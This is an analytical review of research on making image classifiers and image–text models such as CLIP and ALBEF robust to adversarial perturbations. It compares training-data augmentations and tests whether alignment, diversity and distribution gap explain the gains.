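Removing the 727 invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. On the full test set, the estimated human average is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This estimate assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. It is also based on only three people, all on the research team, and on attacks designed to fool the network rather than people. The match with the plateau may therefore be partly coincidence, but the invalid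 images are good evidence that a 100% target is unrealistic at this perturbation limit.

Invalid images can also affect training. The ten-step attack used in training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remained "horse". A generator with no distribution gap would not fix this, because the attack makes the label wrong after the image is generated.

### Synthetic images without adversarial training

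The strong results from synthetic images depend on adversarial training. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested models that had trained in the ordinary way on images from large text-to-image generators. They used a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by only 1/255:

| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
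|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.78% | 20.45% |
| SynViT-B | 16 million synthetic | 50.96% | 5.06% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.27% | 6.31% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million synthetic | 55.11% | 2.02% |

ViT-B and SynViT-B are vision transformers for classification, and SynCLIP is a CLIP model trained on synthetic image–text pairs. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the difference in robustness, because ViT-B kept 27% of its clean accuracy under attack, while SynViT-B kept 10%.

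More synthetic images hardly helped. Under a one-step attack, SynCLIP kept 5% of its clean accuracy when trained on 64 million images and 4% when trained on 371 million. For CLIP models trained on real images, the share rose from 9% to 12%. Replacing bare class names with descriptive captions in the prompts made the generated images more varied and raised SynViT-B's clean accuracy from 51% to 60%, but the share it kept under the one-step attack stayed at 17%.

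Mixing real and synthetic images restored the robustness of the CLIP models. Models trained on a mixture of 371 million images in total kept 12% of their clean accuracy under the one-step attack, the same as models trained on real images alone. Synthetic images could therefore replace some of the real ones without reducing robustness on this measure, but they did not increase it.

These results don't contradict the CIFAR-10 record set with synthetic images alone. Singh and colleagues didn't use adversarial training or generators trained specifically on the target dataset, and they tested on larger and more varied photographs. Their results show that training on synthetic images doesn't by itself make a model robust, but they don't show that such images are useless for adversarial training.

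### Data quality at a larger scale

More real data can also bring only small gains if model size stays the same. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, most of them without adversarial training. The tests used masks, altered colours, noise and artistic versions of objects, with no strict limit on how much an image could change.

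Models trained on ten times more data had an attack success rate 3.16 points lower on average, but they were usually larger too. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors, ten times more data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times larger lowered it by 12.53 points. These estimates are approximate because the models also differ in architecture and training method.

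Careful data selection seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images, and attacks fooled it only 10.3% of the time. Two models of similar size, trained on about 155 times as many images, were almost as robust. These tests are too different from AutoAttack for a direct comparison with the CIFAR-10 results, and they don't isolate the effect of data selection.

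Most CLIP models were less robust than their dataset size would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the cause is the quality of image–text pairs collected from the web. Still, CLIP models with the same architecture almost always became more robust with a larger dataset.

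## Which augmentations make image–text models more robust?

Waseda and colleagues compared seven ways of adding captions or images to an image–text training set. They kept the model, the attack and the training method the same, so differences in robustness should come mainly from the added data. Their main model was CLIP, and they repeated the comparison on ALBEF.

### Multimodal adversarial training (MAT)

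Their training method, multimodal adversarial training (MAT), alters the caption first and then the image. For the caption it uses BERT-Attack, which looks for the words that contribute most to the match with the image and takes up to ten replacements for a word from BERT, a language model. The attack keeps the one-word change that makes the caption least similar to the image. PGD then moves the image away from the altered caption in two steps, without changing any pixel value by more than 2/255:

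$$T' = \arg\min_{\tilde{T}}\ \cos\big(f_I(I),\, f_T(\tilde{T})\big)$$

$$I' = \arg\min_{\tilde{I}}\ \cos\big(f_I(\tilde{I}),\, f_T(T')\big)$$

I and T are the original image and caption, and f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. T̃ is any caption that differs from T by one word, and Ĩ is any image within the perturbation limit. The searches for the altered image I′ and caption T′ are both approximate. Training then adjusts the encoders to lower the contrastive loss on the pairs (I′, T′), so that CLIP still matches an image with its caption after an attacker has changed both.

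Waseda and colleagues chose this recipe after testing several others on Flickr30k. The table shows text recall@1 with no attack and under SGA, along with the time per training step relative to MAT.

| Version of MAT | No attack | SGA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: caption, then image | 83.7% | 37.5% | 1.00 |
| Image moves away from the original image, not the caption | 90.6% | 16.2% | 0.96 |
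| Caption moves away from the original caption, not the image | 83.4% | 33.3% | 0.99 |
| Image first, then caption | 84.4% | 36.3% | 1.00 |
| Caption, image, then caption again | 83.9% | 38.1% | 1.59 |
| Ten PGD steps instead of two | 79.9% | 38.5% | 1.96 |
| Random word edits instead of BERT-Attack | 86.2% | 35.5% | 0.41 |

Robustness depends most on what PGD pushes the image away from. If PGD only pushes it away from the original image, the attack doesn't use the caption, and the trained model loses more than half its robustness to SGA. The order of the two attacks hardly matters, and extra steps aren't worth the time they take.

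Random word edits did almost as well as a deliberate search for the most harmful word and took less than half the time. Waseda and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change only one word has few options, and simple edits cover most of them. Random edits are also one of the seven augmentations, and some of their benefit as an augmentation may come from acting as a weak attack rather than from adding new descriptions.

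### Does training need altered captions?

Waseda and colleagues compared MAT with two defenses that alter only images during training. FARE trains CLIP's image encoder to give an altered image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. TeCoA-ITR, which they adapted from an earlier classification method, trains both encoders to match altered images with unaltered captions.

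MAT and TeCoA-ITR were almost equally robust to an image-only attack on Flickr30k, with text recall@1 of 77.4% and 77.7%. MAT did much better under a text-only attack (72.2% vs. 64.7%) and under SGA (37.5% vs. 27.5%). It therefore gained robustness to changed captions with almost no loss of robustness to changed images, even though it used only two PGD steps in training and TeCoA-ITR used ten.

Newer image-only defenses are still vulnerable to changes in the caption. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* introduces a method that trains only the image encoder and outperforms seven earlier methods in image–text retrieval. On Flickr30k, which the defended CLIP model was not trained on, the average of text recall@1 and recall@10 was about 89% without an attack, 74% under an image-only attack and 54% under a text-only attack.

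Before MAT, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP on both altered images and altered texts in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. They worked mainly on classification, with texts such as "This is a photo of a dog". Their loss has one part that matches altered images with original texts and another that matches original images with altered texts. Waseda and colleagues nevertheless describe their work on MAT as the first on defenses against joint attacks in image–text tasks.

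Zhou and colleagues measured 39.2% accuracy on TinyImageNet under a joint attack after training with both the image and text parts of the loss, compared with 8.7% using only the image part and 1.7% using only the text part. They also tested retrieval on COCO after training on ImageNet. Under Co-Attack, an older joint attack, text recall@1 was 3.9% for the original CLIP, 10.9% after image-only training and 13.2% after training with both parts. Image recall@1 was 7.4% after either kind of training.

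MAT trains on altered images paired with altered texts and works well. Zhou and colleagues decided against such pairs because they expected them to give the model no useful guidance, but that concern seems to have been unfounded, at least for retrieval. Nobody has compared the two methods under the same conditions.

One-word replacements are also only one type of text attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) covers changes of one or two characters, which lowered the retrieval performance of ordinary CLIP models on COCO. Training the text encoder against these changes made it much more robust but slightly reduced performance on unaltered queries. The tests of MAT don't include character changes.

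### One-to-many pairing (MAT+)

MAT pairs each image with a single caption, the first of the five in the dataset, to imitate data from the web. MAT+ adds variants of the caption or the image. For captions, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T),\,\varphi}\Big[\max_{\delta_I,\,\delta_T} L\big(I+\delta_I,\ g_\varphi(I,T)+\delta_T\big)\Big]$$

Here g is the augmentation method, φ is the random choice that determines which caption it returns, and δ_I and δ_T are the attacker's changes. The attack comes after the augmentation, so MAT+ trains on a perturbed version of each variant. For image augmentation, g returns a new image and the caption stays the same.

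With four variants plus the original, each image has five captions. If training uses them equally often, only a fifth of the training pairs are originals. Waseda and colleagues report one training length for each dataset, 5,000 steps on Flickr30k and 10,000 on COCO, with 128 pairs per step. Training therefore uses each of Flickr30k's 29,000 training images about 22 times, and each of COCO's 113,287 only about 11 times. On Flickr30k, MAT pairs an image with the same caption every time, whereas MAT+ uses each of the image's five captions about four times.

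### The seven augmentations

Four of the methods add captions. The simplest, EDA (Easy Data Augmentation), makes the random word edits described earlier. Waseda and colleagues set its strength to 0.3, which gives each word a 30% chance of being changed. That is a high rate for a short caption, and in one of their examples the edits reduced a full description of a boy at a keyboard to "a computer keyboard".

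The language-model rewriting used Llama-2-7B. The prompt contains five human captions for each of three COCO images, to show how differently people describe the same picture, followed by an instruction to write four new versions of the original caption. Llama-2 never receives the image, so it can add correct details only by luck.

InternVL-2.5-2B, a small model that accepts both images and text, generated captions directly from the image. Three of its four prompts restrict what the caption may mention. The main-object prompt excludes the background and all other objects, the background prompt excludes everything in the foreground, and the style prompt excludes all objects.

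The last source is the four human captions per image that the baseline doesn't use. One COCO photograph illustrates how these methods differ:

| Source | Caption |
|---|---|
| Original | "a dog watches an animal on the television" |
| Word edits | "a animal watches an on dog the television" |
| InternVL | "the image shows a brown dog sitting on the floor…" |
| Another person | "large brown dog facing away watching tv with wildlife scene" |

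Some word edits made the dog part of the programme instead of its viewer, and others made the caption nonsensical. The human and InternVL captions both added that the dog is brown. InternVL's captions are much longer than human ones, and the examples that Waseda and colleagues print stop mid-sentence after 30 words.

The other three methods add images. RandAug applies two random edits to the picture, such as a rotation, shift or colour change, at moderate strength. Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes both the text-to-image and the image-to-image variants.

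Running the generative models on COCO took about three days, while training CLIP on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, took about 12 hours. The variants can be reused, so they only need to be generated once.

### Results for CLIP

Each cell below gives text recall@1 and then image recall@1, in percent. SGA can again change each image by at most 2/255 and each caption by at most one word.

| Training | Flickr30k, SGA | COCO, SGA | Flickr30k, no attack | COCO, no attack |
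|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 92.1 / 77.2 | 66.6 / 50.1 |
| FARE | 27.1 / 21.0 | 9.1 / 6.9 | 75.9 / 61.0 | 45.2 / 32.3 |
| TeCoA-ITR | 27.5 / 17.6 | 9.6 / 6.2 | 83.1 / 68.2 | 58.0 / 41.6 |
| MAT | 36.4 / 24.9 | 17.7 / 12.3 | 84.6 / 67.7 | 55.8 / 40.7 |
| MAT+, human captions | 45.6 / 32.2 | 21.3 / 14.5 | 85.7 / 71.9 | 58.9 / 43.1 |
| MAT+, InternVL captions | 40.3 / 27.8 | 18.9 / 12.5 | 84.7 / 69.2 | 56.7 / 39.9 |
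| MAT+, Llama-2 rewriting | 40.0 / 27.4 | 17.0 / 12.6 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 51.8 / 37.7 |
| MAT+, image-to-image | 39.3 / 25.8 | 18.8 / 12.6 | 83.8 / 69.1 | 57.1 / 41.7 |
| MAT+, word edits | 39.1 / 27.5 | 18.4 / 12.9 | 85.4 / 69.5 | 55.9 / 40.2 |
| MAT+, text-to-image | 37.9 / 25.2 | 17.2 / 11.7 | 83.3 / 68.4 | 54.2 / 38.3 |
| MAT+, RandAug | 35.6 / 24.4 | 18.3 / 12.6 | 84.1 / 67.1 | 55.9 / 40.7 |

Human captions were the strongest augmentation, raising text recall under attack by 9.2 points on Flickr30k and 3.6 on COCO. The best synthetic variants, InternVL's captions, raised it by 3.9 and 1.2 points. The human captions cost nothing extra because the datasets already included them. For a dataset with one caption per image, matching this would mean paying people to write about 116,000 more captions at the size of Flickr30k, or 453,000 at the size of COCO.

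More human captions helped even when the attacker changed only the image. With the same training photographs, text recall on Flickr30k under an image-only attack rose from 77.4% with MAT to 82.0% with the extra captions. The extra captions also improved performance without an attack, which adversarial training usually reduces, but a CLIP model with ordinary fine-tuning still scored 6.4 points higher on unaltered Flickr30k pairs.

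The differences among the machine-made variants are small, and some may be due to chance. Waseda and colleagues report 36.4% for MAT on Flickr30k in their main comparison but 37.5% in their more detailed results, which reduces the gain from human captions from 9.2 points to 8.1. They also give two values for text-to-image on COCO, 17.2% and 15.9%. InternVL captions and random word edits differ by 1.2 points on Flickr30k, or 12 of the 1,000 test images, which is about the size of these discrepancies.

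Llama-2 rewriting had the least consistent results. It improved robustness on Flickr30k but reduced text recall on COCO, both under attack and on unaltered pairs, where recall fell by 4 points.

Part of the remaining loss under SGA may be unavoidable, because changing one word can make a caption false. BERT-Attack is meant to substitute words with similar meanings, but it often fails to. In one retrieval example from Waseda and colleagues, it changed a caption for a photograph of a cat on a pile of suitcases to "a someone standing on red colored travel luggage". The model trained with human captions still matched this caption to the photograph, and the test counted the match as correct. Such captions resemble the invalid images Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where the attack had changed what the picture showed.

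### Adding more variants

Waseda and colleagues also tested different numbers of variants per original. Robustness kept improving as they added human captions. With image-to-image variants, it improved up to two per original and could then get worse, which they attribute to a growing distribution gap.

Combining image and caption variants did not help either. CLIP trained on COCO with two image-to-image variants and four human captions for each original pair had a text recall of 20.8% under SGA, slightly below the 21.3% with human captions alone. By the paper's count, the original pairs made up only 12.5% of this training data, so even a small fault in the generated images could distort the distribution. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining better images with the same captions.

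### The three properties and robust accuracy

To explain why some variants worked better than others, Waseda and colleagues plotted their measures of alignment, diversity and distribution gap against robust accuracy. Robust accuracy here is the average of eight results under SGA: text and image recall@1 for CLIP and ALBEF on both datasets.

The averages in this table come from their published results, and the middle column summarises how they describe each kind of variant.

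| Variants | Properties | Average robust recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions | Well aligned, diverse, small gap | 33.1% |
| Image-to-image | Well aligned, diverse, slight gap | 30.6% |
| InternVL captions | Diverse, small gap, less aligned than the originals | 29.9% |
| Word edits | Less aligned than the originals | 28.3% |
| RandAug | Less aligned than the originals | 28.1% |
| Text-to-image | Diverse, large gap | 28.0% |
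| None (MAT) | – | 28.0% |

Waseda and colleagues concluded that a useful variant needs all three properties. The two best methods have all three, and each of the weaker ones lacks at least one. The pattern is less clear for the methods ranked in the middle. InternVL's captions improved robustness more than word edits or RandAug did, but they also have lower alignment scores than the original pairs because the background and style captions leave out the main subject.

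They also concluded that methods work better when they use the other modality, either writing captions from images or making images from captions. A method that ignores the other half of the pair has no way to avoid changes that break the match, so it tends to achieve either diversity or alignment but not both. The averages mostly support this. Human captions, image-to-image and InternVL captions score highest, while word edits and RandAug barely improve on MAT. Llama-2 rewriting, which also ignores the image, averages 27.1% across the same eight tests, lower than MAT without added data.

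Text-to-image is the exception, since its average is no better than MAT's even though it produces varied pictures that match the caption. Waseda and colleagues take this as evidence that a large distribution gap cancels the benefit of diversity. Image-to-image uses the same Stable Diffusion model but starts from the real photograph, so its pictures stay closer to the originals, and its average is 2.6 points higher. This comparison is the best support for their view because the generator is the same. It is still imperfect, since they used two image-to-image variants per original and four text-to-image variants.

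Waseda and colleagues also conclude that adding text works better than adding images, but this is less well supported. They argue that images have so many dimensions that a generator can hardly vary them without leaving the real distribution, while captions are easier to control because language is structured. But the advantage of text comes mainly from the human captions. Among machine-made variants, image-to-image has the highest average, ahead of InternVL's captions. For CLIP alone, InternVL's captions are slightly better than image-to-image on Flickr30k and about equal on COCO.

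The human captions also have an advantage over every generator in the comparison, because they come from the same datasets as the original and test captions and so already match them in style and choice of detail. Their small distribution gap comes from this shared source, so it doesn't show that machine-written text stays close to the real distribution more easily than images do.

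## Do the three properties explain the gains on image–text data?

Waseda and colleagues gave each augmentation a single score, averaged over two models, two datasets and both retrieval directions. If alignment, diversity and distribution gap explain that average, they should also explain most of the individual results. The three properties fit the results for human captions, which helped in every setting. They fit the results for text-to-image pictures less well, because these pictures made ALBEF more robust on Flickr30k but less robust on COCO.

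### Results for ALBEF

ALBEF, like CLIP, learns to match images and texts in a shared space. MAT alters captions for ALBEF as it does for CLIP, but PGD then maximises ALBEF's whole training loss instead of lowering a single cosine similarity. Each cell gives text recall@1, then image recall@1, in percent.

| Training | Flickr30k, SGA | COCO, SGA | Flickr30k, no attack | COCO, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
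| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.5 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 89.5 / 77.7 | 69.9 / 53.6 |
| TeCoA-ITR | 35.5 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 9.5 | 85.4 / 69.3 | 64.8 / 48.6 |
| MAT | 47.1 / 32.9 | 31.2 / 21.2 | 82.0 / 66.3 | 63.9 / 46.2 |
| MAT+, human captions | 52.9 / 38.8 | 36.2 / 23.5 | 85.8 / 72.8 | 68.5 / 49.1 |
| MAT+, image-to-image | 55.2 / 37.6 | 33.2 / 22.4 | 85.1 / 69.8 | 64.9 / 47.1 |
| MAT+, InternVL captions | 48.8 / 35.0 | 35.5 / 20.3 | 85.6 / 71.0 | 66.0 / 49.9 |
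| MAT+, text-to-image | 52.0 / 36.2 | 25.3 / 18.6 | 83.7 / 68.3 | 61.5 / 46.0 |
| MAT+, RandAug | 48.3 / 33.4 | 30.3 / 21.7 | 82.2 / 67.2 | 63.1 / 48.3 |
| MAT+, word edits | 44.6 / 31.2 | 31.5 / 20.9 | 82.2 / 67.9 | 63.9 / 46.8 |

Text-to-image variants raised text recall under SGA by 4.9 points on Flickr30k and lowered it by 5.9 on COCO.

Image-to-image variants beat human captions in text retrieval on Flickr30k, 55.2% to 52.9%. Based on the three properties, human captions should have done better, since they are well aligned and diverse and have a smaller distribution gap. But the lead was 23 of the 1,000 test images, and human captions were ahead in image retrieval and on COCO.

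Word edits and RandAug had opposite effects on CLIP and ALBEF. On Flickr30k, word edits raised CLIP's text recall under SGA by 2.7 points and lowered ALBEF's by 2.5, while RandAug lowered CLIP's by 0.8 and raised ALBEF's by 1.2. The three properties can't account for this reversal, because a caption fits its picture equally well whichever model trains on it. The reversal may be noise, or how much a variant helps may depend partly on the model.

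### Opposite results on two datasets

Splitting the averages by dataset shows what happened to text-to-image. Each figure is the mean of four results under SGA: text and image recall@1 for each of CLIP and ALBEF.

| Variants | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None (MAT) | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| Human captions | 42.4% | 23.9% |
| Image-to-image | 39.5% | 21.8% |
| InternVL captions | 38.0% | 21.8% |
| Text-to-image | 37.8% | 18.2% |
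| Word edits | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| RandAug | 35.4% | 20.7% |

On average, text-to-image does no better than MAT because it gains 2.5 points on Flickr30k but loses 2.4 on COCO. Waseda and colleagues concluded from this average that a large distribution gap had cancelled the benefit of diversity. That clearly didn't happen on Flickr30k, where text-to-image did about as well as InternVL's captions, which have a small gap.

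The first version of this research had a similar split. In *Leveraging Many-To-Many Relationships for Defending Against Visual-Language Adversarial Attacks*, Waseda and Tejero-de-Pablos (2024) trained CLIP against altered images only. Images from a text-to-image model raised text recall under the SGA attack from 27.8% to 31.1% on Flickr30k but left it almost unchanged on COCO (10.2% and 10.0%). They used one image per caption, the one CLIP scored as the best match, so having too many or badly matched images doesn't fully explain the poor result on COCO.

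The three-property account could still hold if the distribution gap differs between the datasets. Stable Diffusion may imitate Flickr30k's photographs better than COCO's. The plot relating the properties to robustness can't show whether it does, because it gives each augmentation only one gap score. Measuring the gap separately on each dataset would settle the question.

Another explanation is that Flickr30k has more to gain from new pictures. It has about a quarter as many training photographs as COCO, so a model trains on each one more often and has more opportunity to memorise it. With four text-to-image variants per original, used equally often, CLIP would train on each real photograph about four times on Flickr30k and about twice on COCO. Generated pictures could then add useful variety to Flickr30k but mainly displace real photographs in COCO. In that case, complementarity would matter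 as well as the distribution gap.

### Word edits and the choice of attack

In the 2024 experiments, random word edits raised text recall under SGA on Flickr30k from 27.8% to 36.4%, slightly more than the four extra human captions, which raised it to 36.0%. This is surprising if alignment is essential, because word edits often break the match between caption and picture.

The likely reason is that Waseda and Tejero-de-Pablos didn't attack captions during training. Only the random word edits exposed the model to changed words, which SGA also uses. Human captions did better under an attack that altered only the images, with 61.1% text recall against 58.0% for word edits and 54.1% with no variants. When MAT included a text attack in training, word edits added only 2.7 points for CLIP under SGA, while human captions added 9.2.

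Word edits still improved results by 3.9 points under the image-only attack and 2.8 points with no attack, which practice against attacks can't easily explain. Imperfect alignment reduces a variant's benefit but doesn't always remove it.

The ranking of machine-made variants also depends on the attack used for testing. An earlier version of the paper by Waseda and colleagues includes results for CLIP on COCO under Co-Attack, the older joint attack. Text recall was 31.4% for MAT and between 28.5% and 31.3% with the five machine-made augmentations, so none of them improved it. Under SGA, four of the five improved it slightly. Human captions helped under both attacks.

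### Ranking variants from one generator

Comparing variants from the same generator removes many of the differences between methods. Waseda and Tejero-de-Pablos had Llama-2 rewrite each caption several times, then used CLIP to rank the rewrites by how well they matched the image. They found that rewriting helped overall but that performance could fall when training used the lowest-ranked rewrites, and concluded that alignment is crucial.

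This is the closest they came to a controlled test of alignment, but a rewrite with a low CLIP score may also be further from the original caption or written in an odder style. They also ranked text-to-image pictures by the same kind of score and found that adding more pictures could hurt. They suggested that the cause was a shift away from real images, especially if the match was poor. They therefore attributed the caption results to alignment and the picture results mainly to distribution gap, although neither test separates the two.

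### BLIP, visual grounding and captioning

BLIP is an image–text model that can also write captions. Waseda and colleagues trained it for retrieval on COCO, where MAT reached 31.3% text recall and 21.0% image recall under SGA. Human captions raised these to 35.6% and 25.7%, and image-to-image variants raised them to 33.5% and 22.9%, the same order as in the overall averages. These two augmentations had the best averages with CLIP and ALBEF, so the test shows that their benefit carries over to a third model, but it doesn't show that variants lacking one of the properties would fail there.

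In visual grounding, a model must find the part of a picture that a phrase describes. The table gives ALBEF's accuracy under SGA on RefCOCO+, a standard dataset for this task.

| Training | Validation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9% | 36.3% | 29.6% |
| TeCoA-ITR | 38.8% | 44.8% | 32.9% |
| MAT | 40.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| MAT+, InternVL captions | 43.2% | 48.1% | 37.1% |
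| MAT+, human captions | 42.0% | 46.5% | 35.7% |
| MAT+, image-to-image | 41.1% | 46.0% | 34.8% |

InternVL's captions beat human ones on all three sets, by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The prompts may be one reason, since they cover the details, the main object and the background separately, which could help a model locate things. If so, a fourth factor helps explain the gains: whether a caption contains the information the task needs, which none of the three scores measures.

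For image captioning, they trained BLIP on COCO and scored its captions with CIDEr, which compares them with human captions and gives more credit for distinctive phrases. Under attack, ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.5, MAT 74.4 and FARE 77.8. MAT has no advantage here because the model's only input is an image, so an attacker has no caption to change. Adding human captions raised MAT's score to 83.6, a large gain, but the extra captions would probably help simply because they are more examples of what the model has to produce.

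### More data or one-to-many pairing?

MAT+ gives the model both more data and several partners for each original. To separate these effects, Waseda and colleagues expanded 30,000 COCO pairs to 90,000 in three different ways. The figures below are recall@1 under SGA. The paper labels them as image recall, but they are probably text recall, because the column labels appear to be swapped.

| Training data | Recall@1 under SGA |
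|---|---|
| 30,000 real pairs | 10.8% |
| The same pairs and 60,000 variants, paired one-to-one | 15.5% |
| The same pairs and 60,000 variants, paired one-to-many | 16.3% |
| 90,000 real pairs | 16.1% |

One-to-many pairing gave the best result and matched the larger real dataset, which is good evidence that the variants are useful. But one-to-one pairing already produced 4.7 of the 5.5 points gained, about 85%, and switching to one-to-many added the other 0.8. This advantage is small under SGA, though Waseda and colleagues call it substantial. It was larger on unaltered pairs.

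Even the 0.8 points may not come from one-to-many pairing itself, because the control, one-to-one pairing, can also lower alignment. A generated picture may not match a new caption even if it matches the original one. For example, given the COCO photograph of a dog watching television, an image-to-image model that follows the original caption, "a dog watches an animal on the television", could turn the brown dog black. The new picture would still fit that caption, but it would no longer fit another person's caption that mentions a large brown dog.

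Another part of the control supports the three-property account better. With the same amount of data, RandAug and word edits helped much less than image-to-image pictures and human captions, so the amount of data can't be the only cause of the gains. The variants that helped less were also less well aligned.

Much of the shared gain may come from less repetition. If the control used the same training length as the main COCO experiments, the model trained on each of the 30,000 pairs about 43 times, but on each of 90,000 only about 14 times. Waseda and Tejero-de-Pablos had already looked for overfitting by comparing results on 1,000 training images and on the test images of Flickr30k. This table gives text recall@1 under an image-only attack:

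| Variants | Training images | Test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 54.0% | 16.4 points |
| Word edits | 68.1% | 58.0% | 10.1 points |
| Text-to-image | 61.6% | 55.9% | 5.7 points |
| Text-to-image, human captions and word edits | 68.1% | 59.1% | 9.0 points |

Variants reduced overfitting in every case. Any variation makes an image–text pair harder to memorise, even if the new caption is partly wrong, which may be why misaligned variants can help. But less overfitting doesn't guarantee better test results. Text-to-image pictures left the smallest difference between training and test recall, mostly because training recall fell by 8.8 points, while test recall rose by only 1.9.

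### Adding more pictures

Robustness drops when there are more than two image-to-image variants per original, which Waseda and colleagues attribute to distribution shift. The changes are small, as the axis ticks in their plot are one point apart for text recall and 0.2 apart for image recall.

Adding variants lowers the share of real pictures, from a third with two variants per original to a fifth with four. It doesn't widen the gap between generated and real pictures, because all the variants come from the same generator. Training could use four variants and still show the model a real picture a third of the time. Researchers working on image classifiers tune this proportion separately for each generator, and the best choice ranges from mostly real to mostly generated images. The two-variant limit may therefore apply only to training that uses every picture equally often.

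Combining generated pictures with human captions had also failed to help in earlier work. In 2024, adding one picture from a text-to-image model to human captions and word edits lowered text recall under SGA from 39.1% to 36.9% on Flickr30k and from 13.6% to 13.2% on COCO.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that the combined data are easily distorted because only 12.5% of the pairs are original. That figure seems wrong. With two new pictures and four new captions added to the originals, there are three pictures and five captions. Pairing every picture with every caption gives 15 pairs, of which one (6.7%) is original. Pairing each new picture or caption only with an original gives seven pairs, including the original pair (14.3%). The stated figure is one in eight, which matches two pictures times four captions with the originals left out.

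The correct share is low enough for their argument, but it is more useful to know that eight of the full set of 15 pairs combine a generated picture with a caption the image generator never used. These pairs have the same problem as the black dog with the "large brown dog" caption. The failure could therefore come from poor alignment as much as from the distribution gap.

### What six averages can show

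The plot has six augmentations and three properties. Even a simple formula with a weight for each property and a constant would have four adjustable numbers to fit six points. The claim that a variant needs all three properties together is more complicated than such a formula. Waseda and colleagues don't fit a formula or report a correlation.

The eight results behind each average are also not fully independent, because they come from four training runs, each tested on both text and image recall. The choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for a test with 1,000 images and recall near 50%, and about 0.6 points for COCO's 5,000 images and recall near 30%. Chance could easily explain the 2.3-point lead of image-to-image over human captions on Flickr30k, but probably not the 5.9 points that text-to-image lost on COCO.

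MAT, the baseline, also has two published figures on Flickr30k. With the higher one, CLIP's gain in text recall from text-to-image augmentation shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.4, and its loss from RandAug grows from 0.8 points to 1.9.

Diversity has the best support of the three. MAT without variants is equivalent to adding exact copies, which are as well aligned as the originals and have no distribution gap but also no diversity. Human captions add diversity while staying aligned with the images and close to the original captions, and they raised the overall average from 28.0% to 33.1%. The evidence on distribution gap comes mainly from comparing image-to-image with text-to-image. Both use the same generator, but their results differ much more on COCO than on Flickr30k. Alignment is the hardest to isolate, because word edits and RandAug score low on both alignment and diversity.

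Waseda and colleagues could reasonably answer that they are describing what a good augmentation needs, not predicting every result, and that averaging is meant to smooth out noise from single runs. Human captions and image-to-image variants have the two best averages, and both helped BLIP too. But the account sets no thresholds, so after a disappointing result one can nearly always find a property that was too low. A more convincing test would score a new augmentation and predict its effect before training.

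### An experiment to separate the properties

The three properties could be varied independently, starting from Flickr30k's human captions:

- **Alignment:** exchange colour words between some of the added captions. Colours stay equally common in the dataset, but some captions become false.
- **Diversity:** give each image either four different captions or four copies of one of them. Across the dataset, average alignment and style stay about the same.
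- **Distribution gap:** rewrite the captions in a wordier style without changing what they state.

These changes aren't fully separate, because a wordier caption is also further from the original. All three scores would therefore need checking before training. Two levels of each property give eight combinations. Every run should have the same length and the same share of original pairs, and repeating each combination with three random seeds would show how much results vary by chance. Testing under an image-only attack as well as SGA would show whether the variants do more than train the model on changed words.

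Waseda and colleagues have released their training code, their text variants and the image-to-image pictures for Flickr30k, so much of the preparation is already done. A MAT run of 5,000 steps takes about 12 hours on one A100, so the 24 runs would take about 12 days. Replacing BERT-Attack with random word edits during training would cut that to about five days but lower text recall under SGA by around two points.

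## What makes a caption useful for robust training?

In MAT+, extra captions enlarge the training set. Captions can also make a model more robust without adding any pairs, if they replace class labels as the text that guides the attack. The attack then pushes the same images in different directions, so the model learns to resist different changes.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog with a collar beside a pond. If the caption is "a photo of a dog", an adversarial attack raises the loss mainly by making the picture look less like a dog to the model. If the caption also mentions the collar and the pond, disturbing those features raises the loss too, and training teaches the model to keep recognising them.

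This could help with zero-shot classification, which tests a model on datasets it wasn't fine-tuned on. CLIP compares each picture with a text such as "a photo of a {class}" for every possible class and chooses the best match. The new classes may depend on features that the training labels didn't cover.

### TeCoA, FARE and QT-AFT

TeCoA, the earliest method for making CLIP robust in zero-shot classification, uses class labels. For an attacked image x′ of class y, its loss is

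$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x'),\, f_T(c_y))\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(\cos(f_I(x'),\, f_T(c_k))\big)}$$

where c_k is the text for class k, and f_I and f_T are CLIP's encoders, as before. Training adjusts only the image encoder.

FARE uses no text and only penalises changes in the image embedding. With f₀ for the original CLIP image encoder and x for the unaltered image, its loss is

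$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \lVert f_I(x') - f_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, added captions to FARE's loss. They call the method Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning (QT-AFT). For image i in a batch, with caption t_i, the loss is

$$L_i = \lVert f_I(x'_i) - f_0(x_i) \rVert^2 - \lambda \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x'_i),\, f_T(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\cos(f_I(x'_i),\, f_T(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

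The second part is the image half of CLIP's contrastive loss. The number λ, set to 10, controls how much the captions count, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity.

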